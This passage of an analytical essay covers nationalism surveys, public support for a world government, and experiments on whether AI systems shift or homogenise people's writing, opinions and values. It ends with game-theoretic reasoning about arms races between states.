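Europeans averaged 3.23 on a nationalism scale from 1 to 5, leaning slightly towards agreement. The Dutch scored lowest, at 2.78, followed by the Germans. Nationalism changed little within each country over 18 years, and the differences between countries were much larger. It tended to fall where it had been high and rise where it had been low, so countries became more alike. This kind of convergence doesn't bring countries closer to sharing a government, because their peoples may just become equally sure of their own superiority.

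Nationalism was weaker in countries with more migrants and stronger in countries where radical-right parties did well. These comparisons between countries don't establish that nationalism rose wherever such parties grew. The parties may also have made their voters more nationalistic.

The three statements are a rough measure, because people who agreed with one often disagreed with another and none is about self-government. A Dane could think Denmark is the best country in the world and still want a European army. Researchers also disagree about what such questions measure. Mader (2025), in *Can Social Identity Theory Address the Measurement Tangle*, notes that different studies have used the same question about national pride to measure nationalism, patriotism and pride itself.

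The 2013 round predates Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's first presidency. The latest round, from 2023, covers 29 countries, including the United States, India and Russia, but ISSP's list does not include China or Britain. The final data came out in March 2026, according to the Institute for Social Research in Zagreb, and no comparison across countries seems to have appeared yet.

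British researchers asked some of the same questions in 2023 and found a steep fall in national feeling. NatCen's *British Social Attitudes 41* (2024) reports that the share of people who would rather be citizens of Britain than of any other country fell from 62% in 2013 to 49% in 2023. The share was 69% in 1995, according to The Independent's *Britons national pride has hit all-time low, new survey claims*. The share who were proud of the country's history fell from 86% to 64% over the same decade to 2023. Yet Britain left the EU during that decade, and in May 2025 the anti-immigration party Reform UK won more seats than any other party in England's local elections.

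In the United States, Republicans and Democrats increasingly differ in national pride, which the national average does not show. IGC (2026), a research institute at Florida State University, combined 23 series of survey questions into an index of pride and patriotism. Republicans now score 89. The gap between them and Democrats was six points four decades ago and is now about six times as wide. One party could therefore campaign on national pride more successfully than before, even if the country as a whole were no prouder.

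### Votes and government policy

Some nationalist parties have grown much faster than national feeling usually changes. Portugal's Chega won about 1% of the vote in 2019 and 23% in 2025. Alternative for Germany doubled its share to 20.8% between 2021 and 2025. In the Netherlands, the least nationalistic of the 20 countries in the ISSP study, Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom came first in the 2023 election with 23.5%, but its share fell to about 17% in 2025.

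A nationalist party can gain votes even if nobody's feelings about the nation have changed. Some of its new voters may have long wanted less immigration but had no party that promised it, or cared more about jobs until immigration rose. Others may simply be tired of the government.

Policy can change even more abruptly. Trump's share of the popular vote rose by only three percentage points between 2020, when he lost, and 2024, when he won. In April 2025 he announced tariffs of at least 10% on goods from nearly every country. The Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for many of them in February 2026, and the government turned to other laws. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization, and Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies. In West Africa, the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the regional bloc ECOWAS in January 2025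 without asking their voters.

Other governments have continued to make common rules. In May 2025 the World Health Organization's remaining members adopted an agreement on pandemics, and a treaty protecting the high seas came into force in January 2026. But a world authority would also need the strongest states to join.

Artificial intelligence provides a current example of a leading state resisting common rules. On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to a Bloomberg report that Business Standard published as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The wording matters because a president could oppose all strict rules without being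 a nationalist, whereas an objection to "globalist" regulation is about who writes the rules. In both reports, he added that his country would not allow such regulation.

Days earlier, the US government had moved to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips in other countries' data centres, so it was willing to make rules that applied abroad, as long as it made them itself. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position is friendlier to common rules, but he did not offer to obey a higher authority, and governments that cooperate can later stop.

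### What kind of world government people want

Citizens might accept sharing power even when their government refuses. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports the largest survey of their views, which covered about 42,000 people between 2017 and 2021 in 17 countries that contain 54% of the world's population.

Ghassim and Pauli randomly divided respondents in each country into groups and described a world government differently to each. One group heard only the words "world government". Another heard that it would be democratic, with people everywhere represented "through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". A third heard that it would have the right and the power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth heard both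 descriptions. In 2021 they also used versions that gave the coronavirus pandemic as the example of a global issue. Because the groups were random, differences between their answers must come from the descriptions, apart from sampling error.

| World government described as | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
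| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as the pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as the pandemic | 72% | 74% |

Most people in 11 of the 17 countries rejected an unspecified world government, and so did a majority overall when every country was weighted equally. Weighting countries by population produced a majority in favor, but that result mostly reflects opinion in India and China, which have two-thirds of the sample's population.

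Telling people that a world government would be democratic and limited to global issues raised support for it by 21 points. People evidently fear a world government less once they hear they could vote for it and it would leave most matters alone. An effect this large also suggests that many had no firm opinion beforehand.

People answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The next table gives the results for the democratic government limited to global issues. The last column, calculated from Ghassim and Pauli's figures, leaves out everyone who only "somewhat" supported it.

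| Country | All support | "Support" or "strongly support" |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 82% | 52% |
| India | 80% | 62% |
| Indonesia | 80% | 47% |
| Kenya | 79% | 64% |
| Colombia | 77% | 54% |
| South Korea | 76% | 35% |
| Hungary | 75% | 38% |
| Turkey | 72% | 54% |
| China | 71% | 32% |
| Spain | 70% | 43% |
| Australia | 68% | 36% |
| Canada | 67% | 38% |
| France | 67% | 28% |
| United Kingdom | 64% | 32% |
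| Argentina | 58% | 36% |
| Russia | 56% | 34% |
| United States | 45% | 20% |

The proposal won a majority everywhere except the United States, where every version failed and 70% opposed the unspecified one. But without the lukewarm supporters, it has a majority in only five countries. A press release from Oxford's politics department, *New research finds overwhelming worldwide public support for a democratic global government*, is right if lukewarm supporters are counted, but "overwhelming" is a poor description of the support without them.

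Support tended to be higher in more populous, less free, poorer and less powerful countries. It averaged 74% in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as partly free or not free, and 64% in free ones. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people with few rights may hope a democratic world government would bring them more, while people in free countries may fear losing the rights they have. If so, some of the people most willing to accept a world government live under governments that would have the most to lose from it and could reject it without their citizens' consent.

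Power matters for a similar reason. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so they would have about the same share of votes in a parliament with seats in proportion to population, much less than their country's share of influence today. Russians, the next least enthusiastic, also live in a nuclear power with a veto in the UN Security Council.

### How much the answers can bear

Ghassim and Pauli offered no middle answer. They also dropped "don't know" from most of their surveys because, in a pilot, many people who chose it expressed opinions in their written comments. But this meant that people with no real preference had to choose a side or skip the question. In a separate set of surveys on global climate policies, which offered a neutral answer, between 11% and 48% of people chose "indifferent", depending on the country and the policy.

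Suppose the world government question had offered a middle answer, and 27% of people, the median in those surveys, had chosen it. If supporters and opponents had switched to it at the same rate, support for the democratic and limited version would have fallen from 69% to 50%, and opposition from 31% to 23%. Supporters would still outnumber opponents by more than two to one, but they might no longer be a majority.

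Hardly anyone skipped the question in most countries, but 31% of the sample in the United States gave no answer, as did 22% in Britain, where the polling company did allow "don't know". The results leave these people out. If they were equally common in every group, the American figure of 45% represents less than a third of all the Americans who heard the proposal.

Respondents also answered without being told what taxes the world government would raise, whether it would have soldiers, or what would happen when it outvoted their own country. The samples came from online panels, which in a country like Kenya will miss many poor and rural people even if the sample matches the population in age and region. And the surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and Trump's return to office. Either event could have raised or lowered support, since a war can make people want a common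 authority or a stronger army.

Even the American opposition depends partly on wording. In an earlier survey of five countries, including the United States, at least 55% in each country supported a "global democracy" with a directly elected government and parliament to "recommend and implement" policies on global issues. Some respondents may have agreed because of the word "recommend" and would not have accepted orders from such a government.

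### Do people mean it when there is a price?

Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, tested whether people sincerely support a global policy that would cost them money. Their main example was a plan to cap the world's carbon emissions, sell permits to polluting companies and share the proceeds equally among all adults. The average person in a rich country would lose money and the world's poorest would gain. In 2023 the researchers explained the plan to 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain, including the amounts people would gain or lose, and quizzed them to check that they understood. In the survey, 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans supported the plan.

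People may have said yes to the climate plan because it sounded generous. To test this, the team gave one group a list of policies and another group the same list plus the plan, then asked each person only how many they supported, so nobody had to reveal which ones. The average was 0.62 higher when the list included the plan, which implies that about 62% supported it. That is close to the 65% who said they supported it when asked directly, and the difference could easily be chance.

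The researchers also asked people to sign a petition, after telling them the results would go to the office of their president or prime minister. American support did not change significantly, and European support fell by 7 points to 69%. When Europeans chose between two random political programmes, only one of which included the plan, 60% chose that one.

Support was weaker when people thought about the drawbacks. Roughly half of Americans who first read six arguments against the plan and three in favour supported it, 11 points fewer than in a comparison group. A real campaign could be much harsher than a list of arguments. An 11-point fall would leave support at 71% in Egypt, the most supportive country in Ghassim and Pauli's study, but would take it below half in Russia and Argentina.

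These tests make it harder to dismiss Ghassim and Pauli's results as people just being polite. But the tests concern a policy, and a person can want every country to pay for carbon without wanting a world government that could make them pay. Fabre and colleagues came closest to asking about authority when they asked whether countries' votes in bodies such as the UN and the International Monetary Fund should be proportional to population. Among people who weren't indifferent, 58% of Americans and 71% of Europeans were in favour. All five countries studied would lose voting power in the Fund, where richer countries have more votes, but gain it in the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote.

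In a later survey, *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, Fabre (2025) questioned 12,001 people in eleven rich countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia, where support might seem less likely. Majorities of those with an opinion accepted nearly every global policy he tested. The least popular policy in every country, and the one with the most obvious cost, was a tax on aviation emissions that would raise flight prices by 30%. It was accepted by 53% overall and 46% in Japan. When he asked whether "my taxes" should go towards solving global problems, 41% agreed and 28% disagreed.

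Fabre also tested whether people support global policies only because they think such policies will never happen. He told half of the respondents about negotiations already under way, which made them more likely to expect large transfers to poor countries. Their support rose slightly, whereas it should have fallen if it were insincere.

Politicians rarely propose these policies, even though so many people accept them, partly because voters seldom think about them. When Fabre let people write freely about their concerns, they mostly mentioned the cost of living and hardly mentioned global inequality. People also underestimate how many others support these policies, so even a majority puts little pressure on its government. The typical respondent guessed that support for the climate plan in their own country was 16 points lower than it was.

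Governments can also put pressure on each other. In Fabre's survey, about 70% of people with an opinion accepted a charge on shipping emissions, with the money returned to countries according to population. Governments had been close to adopting a global carbon price for ships, though with different rules for the money. In October 2025, after the United States threatened to punish countries that supported it, they voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

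### Why proud nationalists might say yes

Most people who feel like citizens of the world also feel like citizens of a country. The World Values Survey has asked about the two identities separately. In one of its earlier waves, 82% of those who strongly identified as global citizens also strongly identified with their nation, and 74% were highly proud of it, according to The Conversation's *Are you more of a nationalist or a cosmopolitan?*. When people have to choose, they usually choose the nation. In 2016, GlobeScan asked people in 19 countries to name their most important identity, and 52% chose national citizenship (84% in Kenya), while 17% chose world citizenship.

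Yet Kenya was among the countries most in favour of a democratic world government a few years later. The two results are compatible because the proposal left national governments in control of everything except global issues. A Kenyan who puts Kenya first has good reason to want a body that could make richer countries cut their emissions, which her own government can't do. Wendt's argument that nations want recognition as equals suggests another reason, since a vote in a world parliament would give Kenyans a standing they lack today.

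This kind of support doesn't require anyone to care less about their country, but it may conceal a disagreement over how to share the seats in a world parliament. Indians may favour a parliament because they expect a sixth of the seats. Hungarians, who are about one in 800 of the world's people, may favour it because they expect small countries to have more influence than they do now. Both said yes to the same question, but they could disagree as soon as negotiations began.

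Some support is less self-interested. In most of the countries he surveyed, Fabre asked people which group they advocate for when they vote. Of the whole sample, 45% chose all humans or all sentient beings, while 32% chose their fellow citizens. Respondents may have overstated their altruism, and all of them came from rich countries. But the result suggests that people can see themselves first as citizens of a country and also want their votes to help foreigners.

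### From a limited authority to a supreme one

Ghassim and Pauli's respondents approved of a government with "the right and the power" to deal with global issues, but somebody would have to decide which issues are global. If each nation decided for itself, it could escape any ruling by calling the matter domestic. Leaving the decision to the world government would let it widen its own powers, and people who had voted for a climate agency might find that agency regulating what they eat and how they heat their homes.

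This problem would arise immediately over Taiwan. The Chinese government regards Taiwan as part of China, so a Chinese supporter of the proposal could assume that the island would stay outside the world government's authority. An American supporter could assume that keeping "international peace" meant preventing a war over Taiwan. Each could sincerely approve of the proposal and regard the other's version as a betrayal.

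A singleton would also have to overrule its members and prevent them from leaving or arming against it. Neither survey team asked people whether they would accept that. They didn't ask Americans, Russians or Indians whether they would give up their nuclear weapons, or anyone whether they would obey a law their own parliament had rejected. Support would probably be lower if they had, given how far it fell when Americans read a list of arguments. Some people might still agree if every other country had to do the same, and a survey could measure how many.

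People seem more willing to start without the most reluctant countries. Fabre asked some respondents about a tax on millionaires that every other country would adopt, and others about one that only some countries would adopt, such as Brazil and EU members, but not China or the United States. Acceptance of the second tax was 68%, only about six percentage points lower than for the first. A group of willing countries could therefore probably win public consent for a common tax, but the two most powerful states would remain outside its authority.

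## Does using AI make people think and value alike? The experiments

Many people hold their views on global taxes or a world parliament loosely, so advice from an AI system could change their minds. Leading models often give similar answers, but these can make people's views more alike only if users adopt them.

### A shift is different from a loss of variety

An AI system can change everybody's views without making anyone more alike. Suppose a user's opinion is at *x* on a scale from 0 to 100, the model's answers amount to position *m*, and a conversation moves the user a fraction *w* of the way towards it. The user ends at

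(1 − *w*)*x* + *wm*

If two users consult the same model, *m* cancels out when we subtract one from the other, and the gap between them becomes 1 − *w* times what it was. With *w* = 0.1, every gap shrinks by 10%, wherever the model stands. The model's position affects only how far the average moves. But if two users consult different models, the gap becomes

(1 − *w*)(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *w*(*m*₁ − *m*₂)

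This is wider than before if the models differ in the same direction as their users and are further apart.

| What users at 40 and 60 consult | Where they end | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 and 60 | 50 | 20 |
| One model at 50 | 41 and 59 | 50 | 18 |
| One model at 90 | 45 and 63 | 54 | 18 |
| Two models, at 10 and 90 | 37 and 63 | 50 | 26 |
| A model that moves everyone up by 4 | 44 and 64 | 54 | 20 |

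The last case breaks the formula's assumption that people move towards a fixed point. It could easily happen, for example if a model always reminds people to think about their careers, whatever they thought before. The average rises as much as it does with a single model at 90, but the gap stays the same. An experiment that measures only the average can't distinguish the two cases.

### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

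In the most direct test of values, *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from an online forum, one at a time. In one, someone has to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person who posted it. They then rated how closely 19 short portraits of people resembled themselves, a standard measure of values.

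AI played a part only in the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. The researchers instructed the models to help people think, without recommending anything or promoting any values.

People who had talked to a model then gave more weight to personal values, such as success and independence, and relatively less to social ones, such as tradition and helping others. Compared with the readers, they moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. All three models had similar effects. Most of the change came from people rating their own advancement higher, and their concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared.

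The people who chatted did not detectably converge on the same ranking of values. Right after the conversation, their rankings had become slightly more varied than the readers' had. By the third dilemma, they differed less in how strongly they preferred some values to others, but they still didn't put the same values first. Their advice didn't converge either, because each person borrowed words and ideas from their own conversation, and the conversations differed.

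The evidence against convergence is weaker than the evidence for a shift. Judging by the reported figures, the experiment could reliably have detected a loss of variety in people's rankings only if the loss was about a quarter or more, so it would probably have missed the 10% loss in the example above. The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may have come from the extra time to think. Every dilemma set personal values against social ones, so the results may not apply to other conflicts.

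A shift that lasts minutes can still affect a decision made in that time, such as whether to take the job. It is much less likely to produce the lasting shared values that a world authority would depend on. However, a system designed to change people can have longer effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five minutes with a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgments changed them for two weeks, while a neutral chat had no effect.

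### Writing that grows alike

Researchers have found much clearer convergence in writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen writers received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

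The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Texts also became more alike within each country. Agarwal and colleagues then trained a simple program to guess the writer's country. It was right for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the email, which gave writers little reason to mention Indian food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not much better than chance.

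Indian writers moved towards American style more than Americans moved towards Indian style. Indians who described the festival of Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used AI wrote more about family gatherings and happiness. For favourite food, the model always suggested pizza or sushi first. Sushi was the choice in three texts that Indians wrote with AI and in none that they wrote without it. The model's choice of festival influenced people less than its phrasing did. It always suggested Christmas first, but about one Indian in eight chose Christmas without AI and only slightly more did with it.

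The similarity scores are less certain than they look, because the researchers treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote the texts. But the tests with the guessing program suggest the same conclusion.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a small OpenAI model, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. Of these, 27 relied on it heavily. The other 28 had it write little or none of the text, and their essays resembled those of people without access.

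The heavy users' essays were very similar, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less like their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote without AI.

But only access to the model was assigned at random, and people decided how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more inclined both to have the model write the essay and to submit a neutral one. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, and would probably show a smaller difference, since half of those with access wrote much as they would have without it.

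Another test by Abdulhai and colleagues does not depend on who chooses to use AI. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models. The students made small changes in many directions, whereas the models made large changes in roughly the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model dropped the "perhaps" and added that America would be unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently. But the students never saw the models' versions and might have rejected them.

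People sometimes submit AI-written judgments as their own. A detection tool classed 21% of the reviews at a leading AI conference in 2026 as AI-generated, although the rules forbade such reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues found that, on average, the AI-generated reviews scored papers a full point higher than human reviews of the same papers and put less weight on clarity and significance. The reviewers may not have believed every word, but the conference used the reviews to choose papers.

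### Same code, different ideas

Two people can use the same words for different ideas. Wording and ideas are easier to measure separately in programming. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs entered in 285 contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem.

Programmers often pick an arbitrary number, called a seed, so that others can reproduce a process that involves chance. Many have long picked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using the number 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 92% by May 2026.

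Programs for the same contest also grew more alike in their variable names and in how they loaded data and drew charts. But programmers did not converge on the same machine-learning methods, and a measure of their overall approach showed no significant change in trend. People who had entered contests before ChatGPT showed the same pattern, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

This is a comparison over time, and other things changed after 2022. Burtch did find that code was more alike in contests where more of the comments seemed to come from AI. On one of two measures, approaches were also slightly more alike in those contests, so AI may have had some effect on ideas too. Contestants also win by finding something their rivals have missed, which gives them an incentive to be different that few people have when they write, for example, an email to their boss.

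Burtch suggests that people leave to AI whatever they don't bother to specify. A programmer who cares about the method will state it and let the assistant choose the random seed. This agrees with MacAskill's expectation that people will follow AI mostly where they have no strong views, and it may explain why Indian writers accepted the model's phrases but seldom its festivals. It also suggests that ideas will converge when people leave the ideas themselves to AI, as they do when they ask an assistant how to vote. Burtch cites research in which stories became more alike when writers used ideas from AI.

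### Persuasion that partly lasts

An AI system that argues for a position can change people's opinions as well as their wording. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which British adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o changed their agreement by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale, 41% more than a written message from the same model did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

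Other effects faded more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), about 14% of the effect of the AI's arguments remained at follow-up, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In another study in the same paper, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to donate to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

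These experiments mostly tested one conversation, whereas many people use AI every day. Suppose each conversation moves a person 10% of the remaining distance to the model's position, and the person then drifts back towards their original view. If a share *r* of the total shift survives until the next conversation, then after many conversations the person will have moved this fraction of the original distance:

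*w* / (1 − (1 − *w*)*r*)

| How often they talk | 14% of a shift survives a month | 40% of a shift survives a month |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 11% | 16% |
| Weekly | 23% | 37% |
| Daily | 64% | 79% |

If everyone used the same model, the gaps between their views would shrink by the same percentages. How often people talk to the model therefore matters more than whether each effect lasts. The daily figures are probably far too high for real users, because few people discuss the same issue every day, and someone who hears an argument for the thirtieth time is unlikely to move another tenth of the way. But they show that an effect that is small and fades in an experiment could still be large in daily life.

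Persuasion also reduces variety only if the model pulls people towards one another. Suppose two people are at 20 and 80 on the scale. A model that disagrees with everybody might pull the first towards 100 and the second towards 0, and with *w* = 0.1 they would end at 28 and 72. A model that agrees with everybody would pull them the other way, to 18 and 82. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared both kinds in a small experiment with 83 people. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% of those whose chatbot agreed with them and 31% of those with a balanced one. People who want an assistant that takes their side may therefore be choosing the kind least likely to bring them closer to their opponents.

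*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a new model was equally persuasive whether it was labelled American or Chinese. Some participants were told one and some the other, and the model then argued against their view on a controversial topic. If this result holds outside the laboratory, distrust of foreign technology won't do much to keep the values of rival blocs from converging, and what the models argue for would matter more.

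Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition after talking to a persuasive AI than after a neutral chat. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Information that was new to people helped change their minds but did not help get them to act. A survey could therefore find that opinions are converging when behaviour is not, or miss a change in behaviour.

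### Machines that write common statements

Some AI systems are designed to help people agree without arguing for any position. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain, typically in groups of five.

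Each member privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The machine counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the members the top statements. The members rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the machine uses their criticism to write a new version.

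People preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, though the mediators were not professionals. More importantly, the groups became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

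Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't become less divided. But the AI may not have been essential, because groups seemed to converge similarly when human mediators wrote the better statement.

Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. On five of nine questions, there was at least some evidence that different groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, though the evidence for this shift was weaker. Opinion did not move on Brexit, the question that most directly concerned sharing power with other countries.

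These results come from ratings made soon after the discussion. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which may not be what they deeply believe. They regard it as an open question whether people will stand by such agreements in the long term without also having built trust.

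That may be enough for negotiators, who need to agree on a text but not on a philosophy. Tessler and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that states could use AI mediation to draft international rules if they all agreed to use it. They also propose a way to include many more people. A thousand people would form 100 groups of ten, and the machine would find a common statement for each group, then look for agreement among the statements, ten at a time. In theory, ten rounds of this would cover all of humanity. But each round would put another step between a person's opinion and the final text, and the proposal still needs testing.

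Between April and July 2024, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025, *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*) used similar methods with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, including Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. The project produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side accepted. This is impressive given the date, but the participants were already working for peace. The result shows that people on opposite sides of a war can agree on a text, but it is little evidence of whether their neighbours would accept it.

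According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe objects to the aim of consensus itself and argues that Habermas did not think discussion should be designed to reach it. A system that rewards wide approval may also favour vague wording, which each side can later read in its own way.

Other systems try to improve the discussion and leave the conclusion to the participants. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans held discussions in groups of three, some after spending seven minutes with an AI that asked about their reasons. The AI's questions led to somewhat better discussions than writing down one's thoughts alone, especially in groups that disagreed, and people reported more empathy for their opponents. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025)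 found that a bot widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was AI.

*Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediation still requires people to read, write and come back as the debate continues, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would allow far more people to take part, but the representatives could reach an agreement without the people they stand for changing their minds.

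### What a long study would have to measure

The evidence so far is strongest for wording and weakest for deep values.

| | Does AI move people in a common direction? | Do people become more alike? | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes, including towards American style | Yes, in essays and code | Unknown once they write without AI |
| Opinions | Yes, if the AI argues for one side | Yes, in small groups with a mediator; otherwise it depends on what the AI argues for | Partly, for persuasion; unknown for mediation |
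| Deep values | Yes, towards personal values | Researchers found no common ranking, but could have missed a small change | No, the shift had gone by the next task |

To learn whether AI is making people's values more similar across the world, researchers would have to follow people in several countries for a year or more. They could hardly keep a control group away from AI for that long, since more than a billion people use language models every week, but they could vary which model people use. In each country, they might randomly assign some people to a model that is the same in every country and others to one made in their own country or bloc. If values became more similar across countries among people using the shared model but not among the others, the shared model would be the likely cause.

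Such a study would have to be large. If the shared model reduced the spread of opinions within a country by 10%, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting this with a single round of questions. Rahman and colleagues' experiment had 50 per group. Detecting a 10% reduction in the gap between two countries whose averages started one standard deviation apart would take about 3,000 people in each of four groups, one for each combination of country and model. Questioning the same people before and after would reduce these numbers.

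Participants would have to write and answer questions without AI, both during the year and some weeks after it ended. Otherwise, researchers would be measuring the assistant's influence on a single answer. Researchers would also need to measure wording, opinions, values and behaviour separately. If they used questions from the World Values Survey, in people's own languages, they could compare the results with four decades of change without AI.

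People who use a model also influence friends who don't. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) offers a way to study this. People and AI systems occupy a five-by-five grid, like Axelrod's villages, and revise their opinions after seeing their neighbours'. The people don't know which neighbours are human. Researchers could run such grids across national borders to see how far a model's opinions spread.

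Chinese rules would make it difficult to give an American model to thousands of people in China. The questions would also have to be political and include some that a world authority would face, such as who should pay for cutting emissions or who should govern a disputed territory.

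## Would shared values be enough for political union?

When two rulers claim the same territory, their shared desire divides them. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant argues that the wish for happiness can't serve as a common law, even though everyone has it. Each person wants his own happiness, so the shared wish can set people against one another. Kant jokingly compares this to the pledge King Francis I of France made to the Emperor Charles V, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also", when both men wanted Milan.

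Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V were Catholic monarchs who prized honour and family glory. They fought over Milan for years, and in 1525 Charles's army took Francis prisoner at Pavia. If one of them had valued Milan less than the other did, he might have let the other have it.

### The same value on both sides of a border

The two kings' wish was indexical, since each wanted Milan for himself. Willingness to fight for one's country, which the World Values Survey asks about, is indexical too. If everyone on earth said yes, values would have converged completely on that question, but a world government would be no closer.

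Two states that share such a value can end up in an arms race even if they understand each other perfectly. Suppose each government cares only about its own country's safety, and the outcomes are as follows, with A's safety given first.

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B disarms, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by disarming. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by disarming. So A arms regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had disarmed.

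Now suppose that each government cares equally about the safety of both countries, and so looks only at the total. The total is 6 if both disarm, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each government now does best by disarming, whatever the other does. With these numbers, even governments that favor their own country will both disarm, as long as each gives the other country's safety more than a third of the weight it gives its own.

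Governments that share a goal can still disagree about facts. Two governments might both want the greatest good of both peoples, but each might believe that its own economic system would enrich everyone and that the other's would ruin everyone. Each might rate the total good at 7 if it alone is armed, 6 if both disarm, 2 if both arm and 0 if only the other is armed. Arming is again the best choice for each, whatever the other does. Some American and Soviet leaders in the Cold War sincerely held beliefs like these.

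Better evidence could narrow that disagreement without ending the arms race. Suppose each government comes to think that being the only armed power would produce a total of 5, compared with 6 if both disarmed. If it expects the other to disarm with probability *q*, disarming is worth 6*q* and arming is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so disarming is better only when *q* is above two-thirds. Two governments that shared a goal and both wanted to disarm would therefore stay armed if each thought the other had a 60% chance of disarming. Inspectors from a common authority could give each government enough confidence that the other would disarm. People with shared values might therefore still need such an authority, though they would probably find it easier to accept.

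### How many states would suit people best

Even states that trust each other may prefer to stay separate. Merging would spread the cost of government over more taxpayers, but the larger state would have to serve people with more varied preferences (Alesina and Spolaore, *On the Number and Size of Nations*, 1997).

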